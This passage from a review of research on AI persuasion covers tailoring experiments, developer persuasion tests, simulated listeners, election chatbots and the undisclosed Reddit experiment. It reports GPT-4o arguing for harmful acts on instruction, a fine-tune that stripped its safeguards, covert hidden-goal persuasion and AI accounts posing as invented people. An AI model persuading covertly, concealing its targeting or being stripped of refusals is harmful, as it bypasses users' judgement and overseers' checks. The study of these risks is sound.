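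In the information-tailored dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo received the person's claim and their reasons for it, and tailored its counterargument to those reasons. In the values-tailored dialogue, it also received a summary of what the person had written about their values. It was instructed to work these values in naturally, without making it obvious that it knew them. In a third group, GPT-4o told people that their claim was false without giving evidence or a reasoned argument.

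Compared with this bare contradiction, the information-tailored dialogue lowered belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.7 points, and the values-tailored dialogue lowered it by 2.4. The 1.3-point difference between the dialogues was not significant. Given its standard error, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about 3.9 points in favour of information to 1.2 points in favour of values, so a large advantage for values is unlikely. People's confidence in their own claims followed the same pattern, and the 2.0-point gap was also not significant.

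According to the abstract, both dialogues reduced confidence in the claims, compared with a neutral conversation and with the bare contradiction. The supplementary tables support this better for the informational dialogue than for the values-tailored one. Only the first experiment, with about 1,170 people, included the values-tailored dialogue, so it was never compared with the neutral conversation (a debate about cats and dogs) used in the second. The values-tailored dialogue's advantage over the bare contradiction was also no longer statistically significant after Hopkins and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

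When the dialogues took place in a chat window, 15% of people dropped out of the information-tailored version and 13% out of the values-tailored one, compared with 7% for the contradiction. This difference could have exaggerated the effects, but counting everyone who left as unchanged gave almost the same results.

All of these conversations, including the bare contradiction, began from the person's own claim, so the experiment can't show how tailoring to values compares with a generic argument, or how much knowing the person's reasons contributed. It does show that knowing a person's values made no detectable difference when the model already had their reasons and was free to use evidence.

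### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different kinds of data. Demographic facts are a weak guide to what one person thinks, and the clearest null result comes from a study that relied on them. Psychological profiles should be a better guide, which fits the gains that Matz and colleagues found. But tailoring to values, which are also personal, didn't help Hopkins and colleagues' model, so better data can't be the whole explanation.

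Whether tailoring helps probably also depends on the topic. A love of adventure is a good reason to choose an adventurous holiday, but it has much less bearing on whether to impose sanctions on China, where the strongest considerations are the same for everybody. On a topic like sanctions, a model told to write for a nurse from Ohio may leave out the best general argument to make room for one about nursing. This would also explain how generic messages could beat tailored ones.

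Hackenburg and Margetts thought that tailoring might help more in a conversation than in a single message, since a model has more chances to use information about the listener. But the listener also supplies information during a conversation, which could make existing data about him less useful. Once the neighbour has mentioned his parking space, his age and party add little. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' much larger experiments on British politics, personalisation added less than half a point on average.

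In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants argued a side assigned at random, so what they typed was a poor guide to what they believed. The six facts may have given GPT-4 more information about them than the debate did. GPT-4 was also instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right point mattered more. If the gain from personalisation was real, it may depend on both conditions, and ordinary conversations with chatbots have neither. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and there is little other evidence. Only one of the comparisons of models with humans that Hölbling and colleagues reviewed explicitly used personalisation.

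### Consideration and exploitation

Most people tailor what they say every day, and others rarely object. A doctor who knows that a patient wants to dance at his granddaughter's wedding may mention it when she explains why he should take his tablets. Taking them affects his chances of dancing there, and he can decide how much that matters to him. But suppose a betting company learns that a customer is lonely and bets most after midnight, and sends him offers then. His loneliness makes the offers harder to refuse without giving him a reason to bet, so the company is bypassing his judgement, which is manipulation by the definition used here.

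Moral reframing can fall on either side of this line. The loyalty argument for same-sex marriage is that gay couples are patriotic too, which is relevant to conservatives who had assumed otherwise. The purity argument for universal health care describes uninsured people as unclean and diseased. Preventing infection is a real reason to treat people, but the argument was designed to provoke disgust, and it disparages the people it is supposed to help.

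A speaker may also appeal to values they don't share. This can be honest. For example, a secular campaigner can tell a churchgoer that a policy fits the church's teaching, if it does and the campaigner doesn't pretend to be devout. Some people are still uncomfortable with it. Among those who recognised the reframed argument as more persuasive, 20% of liberals and 6% of conservatives said they wouldn't send it.

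Secrecy about tailoring is harder to defend. Hackenburg and Margetts instructed their models to conceal the information they had about the listener, as did Hopkins and colleagues. Hackenburg and Margetts wanted to imitate real campaigns and measure the largest possible effect, and they cite evidence that people think less of a message once they realise it was targeted at them. When friends choose their words to suit you without saying so, you can allow for it because you know roughly what they know about you. Someone talking to a chatbot may have no idea that it has a summary of their values. *Sensed but Not Told* concerns an even less visible kind of tailoring, in which people aren't told that a model is adapting to their physiological signals.

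Tailoring can also mislead people without lying to any of them. A campaign could tell shopkeepers that the cycle lane will bring in visitors and tell residents of the same street that it will keep traffic away. Both claims might be true, but a resident who dislikes visitors would want to hear what the shopkeepers heard. Everyone can read and argue about the case made in a leaflet, but when the campaign makes its case in private conversations, only the campaign sees all the versions.

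A mediator who explains one party's proposal in terms of the other's values is doing something close to moral reframing, and both parties may welcome it. Willer has called morality a possible "bridge" between political opponents. But moral arguments can also make people see a practical question as a matter of principle, which is harder to compromise on.

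## Persuasion tests on simulated listeners and tests run by developers

AI developers want to know how persuasive a model is before they release it, but they may train several versions in a few weeks, and recruiting thousands of people to talk to each one would be slow and expensive. OpenAI ran into this problem with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. According to the *o3 mini system card*, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, the company ran its two persuasion tests with human raters on a nearly finished version. It ran nearly all its other tests on the released version, and judged that the persuasion results still held for that version.

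Developers and academics have tried three ways to test persuasion with fewer human participants. In the first, one model tries to persuade another, which then reports its opinion. In the second, a model scores how persuasive arguments or conversations are. In the third, a model reads a person's conversation with a chatbot and predicts how much the person's opinion changed.

### The developers' early tests

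The best-known tests date from 2024, and several still relied on human raters. OpenAI named one after ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Raters compared a model's argument with a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI (2024) included the test in the system card for o1, its first full reasoning model. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models beat the human reply about 80% to 90% of the time, so OpenAI placed them at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers. It counted only scores above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. OpenAI rated o1's persuasion risk as "medium" and concluded that the model did not outperform top human writers.

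One OpenAI test compared models' arguments with random forum replies, which are easy to beat. Raters judged which argument was more persuasive, not whether it changed their own minds. In another OpenAI test, people compared political messages from successive generations of models. This can show whether models are becoming more persuasive, but not how they compare with people.

Two further tests, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, used no people. In MakeMePay one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to get the other to say a particular word. The outcome is easy to check, because the listener either complies or doesn't. But Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) object in *Persuade Me if You Can* that the results may not carry over to ordinary persuasion because the scenarios are so specific.

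Anthropic's 2024 study was closer to a standard persuasion experiment. People rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. According to Bozdag and colleagues' summary, Claude 3 Opus was nearly as persuasive as human writers, followed by the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and the older Claude 2.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested manipulation on people. The results differed significantly between the UK, the US and India, so a single simulated listener could hardly have represented people in all three countries.

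### Models persuading models

In Persuade Me If You Can, a test built by Bozdag and colleagues, one model argues for a claim and another plays the listener. The listener first states its view and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). It gives a new rating after each argument and a final one at the end. The persuader gets one attempt in the short version and up to four in the long one.

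The score is the change in agreement as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

Score for a rise = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (5 − first rating)

Score for a fall = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (first rating − 1)

A listener that goes from 2 to 4 scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. One that goes from 4 to 5 scores 1, although it moved only half as far. One that drops from 2 to 1 scores −1, which cancels out a complete conversion when the scores are averaged. Averaging by persuader measures how persuasive each model is, and averaging by listener measures how easily each is persuaded.

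The claims included 961 on matters of opinion and 817 that were wrong answers to factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both were roughly 30% more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku. The two differed much more as listeners. GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false claims than Llama-3.3-70B, but in long conversations about matters of opinion it was easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

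Models sometimes report an opinion that they don't apply consistently, so Bozdag and colleagues checked the ratings in several ways. When they asked for opinions repeatedly with no persuasion in between, most listeners' average answers were within about half a point of the original. Llama-3.1-8B's differed by 1.13 points, so a one-point shift in that model is weak evidence of persuasion. Human annotators read 125 conversations and agreed with the listener's rating 76% of the time on whether the listener was for, against or neutral. The listeners also usually chose multiple-choice answers that matched their stated opinions.

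These checks show that the ratings usually match the listener's position in the conversation, but not that a person would have moved in the same way. The closest evidence for that is that the test ranked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2 in the same order as Anthropic's tests with human participants. But three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a test unrelated to human persuasion would have a one-in-six chance of producing the same order.

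In an odd failure of the simulation, listeners' agreement with false claims often dropped when the researchers asked for a final opinion. Bozdag and colleagues think that strong listeners had instead persuaded weaker persuaders. The two would then agree with each other, but no longer about the original claim, so the listener's rating would fall when it was shown that claim again.

### Counting attempts instead of successes

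The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues built to measure whether models try to persuade, depends much less on a realistic listener. Its main results come from the persuader's first reply, so the listener only has to open the conversation by disagreeing with the claim.

The test has 600 claims in six categories, ranging from harmless facts to incitement of serious violence. All the models argued for the harmless claims. On the most harmful ones, o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always refused, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o tried in more than half. These were the models of mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

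When instructed to talk a user into seriously harmful acts, GPT-4o tried to do so for 59 of 100 acts. When the user asked for help with the same acts, it refused every time. OpenAI's training had evidently taught it to recognise a request for help with a crime more reliably than an instruction to encourage one.

Further training could remove what resistance there was. Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, without access to the model's internal workings, to train GPT-4o to bypass its safeguards. The fine-tuned model tried to persuade on 93% to 100% of claims in every category of serious harm.

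Three researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand, and their majority verdict matched the model judge's 84% of the time. GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful claims was 64% with the original judge and changed little with four other judge models, ranging from 56% to 65%. But when the judge used a 100-level scale to grade how hard a model was trying, it did little better than chance and repeatedly gave scores such as 85, so the test records only whether the model tried to persuade.

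### Whether simulated listeners behave like people

A test that measures whether a model succeeds at persuasion needs a simulated listener that is persuaded by roughly the same things as a person. Models differ too much for all of them to be suitable listeners. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) paired eight models as persuaders and listeners in moral dilemmas and found that they varied far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. The score could therefore depend more on which listener a developer chooses than on which model is being tested.

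Huang, Kwak and An (2026) measured this susceptibility in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, using 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of the wrong answers. After each of four messages, the researchers asked the question again separately, so that a listener's polite reply to the persuader wouldn't count as a change of mind. The table shows how often each model avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

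| Listener | Resisted all four messages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 49.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.5% |

Llama 3.2-3B was usually persuaded by the first message. GPT-4o-mini's lead may be partly due to the choice of questions, since Huang and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4o, a model from the same family, had answered with at least 95% confidence. None of the six was a frontier model.

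The larger Qwen model was persuaded more often than the smaller one, whereas earlier research cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. Whichever pattern is more typical, a developer who replaces the model used as the simulated listener can't compare scores from before and after the change.

How persuasive a model appears can also depend heavily on a single sentence in the listener's instructions. Later in the study, Huang and colleagues told the listening models to keep to correct answers even when they met persuasive arguments, and GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60.1% to 95.0%.

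Asking models to state their confidence lowered their average resistance to persuasion in 12 of 18 combinations of model and topic. By contrast, psychologists have found that repeatedly expressing an attitude tends to make people hold it more firmly. The result for models is a problem for tests that repeatedly ask a simulated listener for its opinion, because asking may make the listener easier to persuade.

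Simulated listeners may also respond to different kinds of argument than real people do. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), appeals to authority and evidence produced the most lasting changes in a GPT model and a Mistral model, while a Llama model changed its position most often when the persuader used no persuasive tactic. When Moore and colleagues analysed conversations with real people, they found that people moved slightly less towards the persuader's side when the persuader appealed to authority. This is only a correlation, and their own sample had 32 people, but they found the same pattern in Salvi and colleagues' 750 debates.

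### A listener with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues tried to build a more realistic listener. Most simulated listeners are ordinary language models with instructions to act as someone who holds an opinion. Theirs keeps its opinions in a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs that each have a probability. Belief that social media make people stupid might depend partly on belief that short videos reduce attention spans. After each message, the listener goes through three steps:

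1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and marks which beliefs each one bears on, how relevant it is and whether it appeals to logic, emotion or authority.
2. Each claim raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, which changes the probability of the main opinion.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

The researchers compared this listener with two ordinary ones, one of which could read a description of the network but didn't update it. They also tested whether the listeners could tell an argument from an assertion, using a crude persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The third column below shows how much further the crude persuader moved each listener than GPT-5 did. The last column shows how much each listener's movement depended on whether the persuader argued for or against a claim.

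| Listener | Human-likeness, 0 to 100 | Extra movement from bare assertion, in points | Gap between "for" and "against", in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | – | – |
| Ordinary model | 64.7 | +7.6 | 15.4 |
| Ordinary model with description of network | 64.2 | +9.8 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | −6.9 | 7.7 |

Both ordinary simulated listeners moved more in response to bare assertion than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, an ordinary listener moved 0.3 points in response to GPT-5 and 89 points in response to mere repetition. People don't seem to respond this way. In Hopkins and colleagues' experiments on election fraud, bare contradiction moved participants less than reasons did.

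The choice of listener also changed which persuader won. Moore and colleagues ranked the crude persuader against five strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. It came second with the ordinary listener, first with the listener that had the description, and last with the Bayesian one. A developer who trained a model against either of the first two listeners might teach it to repeat itself.

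It is less certain how realistic the Bayesian listener is. Its human-likeness scores came from a language model, GPT-5.4. Its resistance to bare assertion is also partly built in, since a message without reasons gives the network little to update on. When the listeners were compared more directly with the answers of 76 people on one topic, the Bayesian listener's average error was 14.3 points and the ordinary listener's was 14.5, a difference too small to show which listener is more realistic.

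A high score with a simulated listener is therefore good evidence that a model will argue for a position when told to, and that it can persuade that particular listener under those instructions. The score can't be converted into an expected shift in human opinion, and even the ranking of persuaders may not hold for people. The test is more directly useful when the real listener will also be a model, such as a customer service assistant that someone is trying to talk out of its rules. If that assistant gives in to repetition during the test, it has a real weakness.

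### Predicting how far a person will move

Model judges score the conversation directly, so they don't need a simulated listener. The judge in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 5. A persuader gets a 4 if it builds rapport and fits compelling arguments to the listener's interests, and a 5 if its arguments are highly personalised and transform the listener's perspective. The scale gives higher scores for tailoring, although tailoring hasn't reliably made models more persuasive in experiments with people.

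In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) compared such judgements with real changes of mind. They asked 1,035 people in the US and the UK to choose an everyday question and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some conversations the model had a hidden goal. Someone who asked whether to start investing, for example, might get a model secretly trying to sell risky investments, or one whose hidden goal was meant to benefit them. Some versions of the model also had a profile of the participant. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as whether investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. The researchers told participants about the hidden goals afterwards.

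GPT-4o then scored the conversations using instructions from earlier research on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Scores for deception, manipulative tactics and unethical strategies had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved. The 1-to-5 persuasiveness scale had the highest correlation, at only 0.14. A detector can correctly label a message manipulative even if the message changes no one's mind, but its score is a very poor measure of how much influence the message had.

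Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The correlation between the predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, much higher than the detectors'. Also giving the models people's demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference.

Those correlations are less useful than they sound. People's shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average shift for everyone would give a typical error of about 22 points. By the same measure, GPT-4o's typical error was 20.0 points and Llama-3.1-70B's was 21.9, which is almost no better than predicting the average.

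Developers mostly care about average effects, where many individual errors cancel out, but three of the models were also wrong on average. Without the personal details, GPT-4o underestimated the shift by 1.3 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama overestimated it by 2.1 and 2.8. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no clear average error. Errors of one to three points matter when the difference between two versions of a model may be only three or four points. A constant error would cancel out in a comparison, but Llama's overestimate was larger when the chatbot had a harmful goal.

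The predictions could also draw on people's own replies in the conversations, which showed whether someone had conceded a point or objected. In a fully automated test, another model would have to write those replies, so the test would again depend on a simulated listener.

Training a model on data from people can make its predictions of persuasion more useful. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on real conversations about British politics, and its predictions were good enough to make open models more persuasive.

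## Evidence from everyday use and political campaigns

Researchers paid almost everyone in the persuasion experiments to take part, and often ensured that they gave the material some attention. In a survey experiment for *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), participants who talked to a chatbot or watched a video of someone explaining a political position had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. Someone who gets a text message from a campaign can delete it immediately. The effect on an electorate therefore depends partly on how many people would talk to a chatbot without being paid, and Simon thinks getting their attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

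### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups to measure persuasion under more ordinary conditions. The first group spent eight weeks with a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

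Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, those shifts would be 0.85 points and 9 points. For a question with two possible answers, Kalla puts the equivalent shifts at 1 and 21 percentage points.

The overt conversation had an effect similar to those in survey experiments, so the covert chatbot's small effect wasn't due to unusually stubborn participants or a policy on which nobody would change their mind. The estimate for the covert chatbot is imprecise, though. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for people's earlier answers. The true effect could be zero or as much as a third of the overt one.

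Kalla infers that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into overt persuasion. This is reasonable for chatbots that people open for their own purposes. How far it extends to other topics depends on why the effect was so small:

Average effect = share of people who discussed the policy × effect on those people

If one person in ten discussed the policy, and the covert arguments moved those people as much as the overt conversation moved others, the average effect would be 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, almost exactly the observed result. In that case, a covert chatbot could have much more influence on subjects that people raise every week, such as their health. But if everyone discussed the policy, the covert arguments must have been weak, and they would probably be weak on those subjects too.

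Timing may explain some of the gap, since much of a chatbot's effect on political opinions can fade within a month. The overt conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had probably faded less than that of an argument from the second week.

The choice of chatbot may also matter. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on immigration and the minimum wage, and found that some were more persuasive than others. Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed people with different views in opposite directions. A company with a political aim would push all its users the same way, and a shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million users is 100,000 people.

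### People who ask for advice

Kalla's chatbot could address its subject only when that subject came up in conversation, but some people go to a chatbot with a political question in mind. Surveys estimate that 8% to 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is worded, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the CITP Blog of a technology policy centre at Princeton University.

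In the final days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions to ChatGPT through each person's own account, twice with the chatbot's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two model judges rated the slant of every answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on that scale. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

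A week after the election, researchers asked ChatGPT, through 167 users' accounts, whom the users should have voted for. It named a candidate, usually a Democrat, in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). Before the election, 78% of the voting-advice questions had produced answers citing Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. OpenAI's special arrangements for the election may therefore have kept recommendations rare before the vote, although phrasing the question in the past tense could also have made ChatGPT less cautious.

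The audits measured the slant in what ChatGPT wrote but did not test whether it changed readers' beliefs. If it did, it would mostly strengthen views they already held, and that effect would not show up in an average across both parties.

Chatbots can also affect an election without changing anyone's opinion, by giving a wrong date that causes a voter to miss a deadline. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have caused someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about a third of these questions, and told one user that Michigan's registration deadlines were later than they were. Anthropic objected that the researchers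 had partly tested Claude through its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said a separate comparison with the web version gave similar results.

Campaigns have noticed that voters consult chatbots. Run for Something, an organisation that encourages people on the American left to stand for office, built a system to track what chatbots say about candidates, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). One candidate for a transport board near Denver found that chatbots didn't recognise the office he was running for. He got profiles for himself and his opponents onto Ballotpedia, an election reference website, so that the site would list the race. This was harmless and probably useful to voters. But someone who plants misleading material where chatbots will find it could also reach people when they ask for advice,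 without having to win their attention first.

Advice may have more influence when the person asking has no firm view. Anthropic tested this with 50 professional analysts, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to evaluate an advisory programme run by an invented farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. A coin toss determined which option the assistant favoured, and nobody told the analysts.

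The analysts chose the assistant's option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if it had no influence. Among those who already had a preference, 60% switched when the assistant disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 52% thought of the final recommendation as more their own than the assistant's. The assistant's effect on their choices was much larger than the effect Kalla found, but the two options were almost equally good and the analysts had asked for help choosing between them. Anthropic had also deliberately strengthened the assistant's preferences, and warned that the influence could be weaker in ordinary work.

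### How often models persuade unasked

The assistant in Anthropic's experiment and Kalla's covert chatbot both had a side to support. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (April 2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra examined what models do when they have no side to support. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The simulated users replied in 15 styles, such as venting, correcting the model or asking for facts. In a comparison condition, the models had explicit instructions to persuade.

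Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. Even without instructions to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts.

The 99.96% rate is less alarming than it sounds because it rests on a broad definition of persuasion. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and in 82% of replies to requests for simple explanations. By this definition, a model that gives reasons for its answer is persuading. Long, structured replies also have more room for a technique than short comments do. Akbulut and colleagues, who looked only for manipulative cues, found far fewer.

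Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a persuasive technique in a message doesn't show that the message is persuasive. Their users were simulated, so nobody's beliefs could change. The study is more useful for showing how instructions changed the models' replies. Models told to persuade encouraged users to reflect in only 3.7% of replies, 17.6 percentage points less than in their ordinary answers. The ordinary answers therefore seem to have left users more room to decide, and tests of deliberate persuasion are a poor guide to how models usually talk.

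Mental health was a partial exception to the reliance on logic. On that topic, 53.1% of replies offered encouragement, compared with 19.6% across all topics. Poungpeth and colleagues think encouragement suits the subject, but worry that constant affirmation could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help.

### Campaigns that text voters

During the 2026 midterms, some political campaigns used language models to hold text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The model usually draws on speeches, press releases and other approved material from the campaign instead of the open web. It sends the first message, and if the voter replies, a second model may check the first model's answer before it goes out. One vendor, Convos.ai, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work on the campaign),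 and the campaign can use the scores to decide whom to contact again.

Vector Political, a Democratic firm, said it had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations:

35,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = about 1.2 conversations per 100 messages

As an illustration, suppose that each conversation moves a voter's opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale. That is more than chatbots moved American voters' support for presidential candidates in an experiment, and less than the best models moved people on British policies. The average effect is then:

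0.0117 × 6 = about 0.07 points per message sent

The calculation assumes that people who reply to a campaign are as easy to persuade as paid participants, and that everyone else is unaffected. Either assumption could be wrong. People who reply may already support the candidate, or they may just want to argue. Vector's figure also counts messages rather than voters, so if the firm texted people several times, the share of voters who had a conversation would be higher than 1.2%.

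The estimate for another campaign is similar. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 messages and had about 400 exchanges, a rate of 1.7%. With the same assumed effect, that comes to 0.10 points per message.

The method can still be useful despite a low average, since an extra message costs little and the conversations can be long. Vector said 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour, which few survey participants do. But the cost of reaching people removes much of the saving from replacing human persuaders. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with a model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods.

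Vector trains its agents in deep canvassing, the listening-based technique that did poorly in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments. The technique might work better in a campaign than in those experiments, because a voter who feels ignored can stop replying.

An agent's effect on voters may also depend on what they know about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Parsi's campaign told people at the start that they were texting a chatbot. A demonstration by Convos.ai opened with "I'm an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which could equally describe a person, though the program called itself a digital assistant when asked. Most states don't require campaigns to disclose that they are using a chatbot.

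### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

For several months, researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose arguments OpenAI had used as a human benchmark. Neither the forum's users nor its moderators knew. People who post there can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, so the researchers could measure persuasion without a survey. In one version, another model guessed personal details such as the poster's age and politics from their earlier posts, and the commenting model used these to tailor its argument.

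*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's extended abstract, claimed that the models' comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The readers were unpaid and had no reason to please a researcher. But they had published an opinion and asked strangers to argue with it, so the models hardly had to win their attention. As in OpenAI's test, the human comments were easy to beat, and a delta doesn't record how much someone's view changed or for how long. The result shows that models can persuade people who are looking for a counterargument, but it doesn't show that they can persuade anyone else.

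The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers had told them about it. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some of the accounts had also posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. This was deceptive however good the arguments were, and it also weakens the scientific result, because readers may have been persuaded by a survivor's supposed experience rather than by the model's reasoning. The researchers replied that they had checked the comments for harm before posting them and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible.

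The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team agreed not to publish its results. The claimed success rates therefore come only from a short abstract by researchers who have never publicly identified themselves. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), by other researchers, analyses the persuasive tactics the models used in the covert accounts, which adds to what is known about the models' methods but not about how well they worked.

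### Whether outsiders would notice

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that models haven't been as persuasive in the real world as they are in experiments. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that beat professional canvassers at changing opinions and, in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, at raising donations. Tadepalli reasons that if this ability worked outside a study, there should be signs of it by now. His explanation, which is close to Simon's, is that models can win an argument but can't make anyone listen to it.

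The midterms seem to support him. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the*. More than 90% of the money supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost, as NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports. Strategists thought many of the advertisements, such as one showing a Trojan horse full of left-wing politicians in bronze armour, were too absurd to convince anyone.

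Election results can't show what effect the advertisements had, because there was no comparable election without them. Without the advertisements, the Republicans might have lost by more or by less. The advertisements are also poor evidence about chatbots, because viewers can't ask an advertisement questions.

Evidence from foreign influence operations supports Tadepalli somewhat better. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of accounts linked to China, active on X before the midterms, drew most of their attention from within their own circles, as his argument predicts. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, warned that other operations may have gone unnoticed and that their targets have a reason to keep quiet. The Reddit experiment shows that such activity can go unnoticed. Researchers used models to argue with the forum's users for months, apparently with some success,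 and the moderators learned of it only because the researchers told them.

Tadepalli describes persuasion as a rare case in which results on a hard-to-score ability can be checked against the real world. This check can rule out dramatic effects, since a technology that moved whole electorates by 10 points would be hard to miss, but not shifts of a point or less, because even a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, reaches a similar conclusion to Tadepalli's, with less confidence, and says it is surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive current models are. Linch also counts building relationships and capturing attention as persuasion, and a ten-minute conversation with a paid participant barely tests these.

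A campaign could measure its own effect more precisely by sending everyone the same opening message and randomly deciding in advance whether the agent will try to persuade those who reply or talk to them about something neutral. The campaign would then compare only the people who replied. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, fewer than 300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, provided they answered a question about their views afterwards. A firm with 35,000 conversations could run that test many times. Comparing everyone the campaign texts with everyone it doesn't would be impractical, because an 80% chance of detecting a 0.07-point effect would require about 2 million people in each group.

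## Safety concerns about persuasive models and the safeguards proposed

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) set out most of the arguments researchers still have about persuasive models, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. Barnes argued that friends and partners probably influence people much more than strangers or political canvassers do, because they spend so much time with them, and that a model could give that much attention to everyone. She also took seriously the evidence that persuasion is hard, since evolution should have made people difficult to manipulate in a short exchange with a stranger, and political canvassing seemed to have small effects.

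She described three products that would worry her. She then guessed the odds that developers could build each one with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans:

- a persuader that half of people trust above other sources for days after one conversation, although they know it may lie (15%);
- a companion that, after some months, influences half of its users as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would (30%);
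- an assistant so reliable on questions people can check that half of them also rely on it for questions they can't, and let it filter their news (30%).

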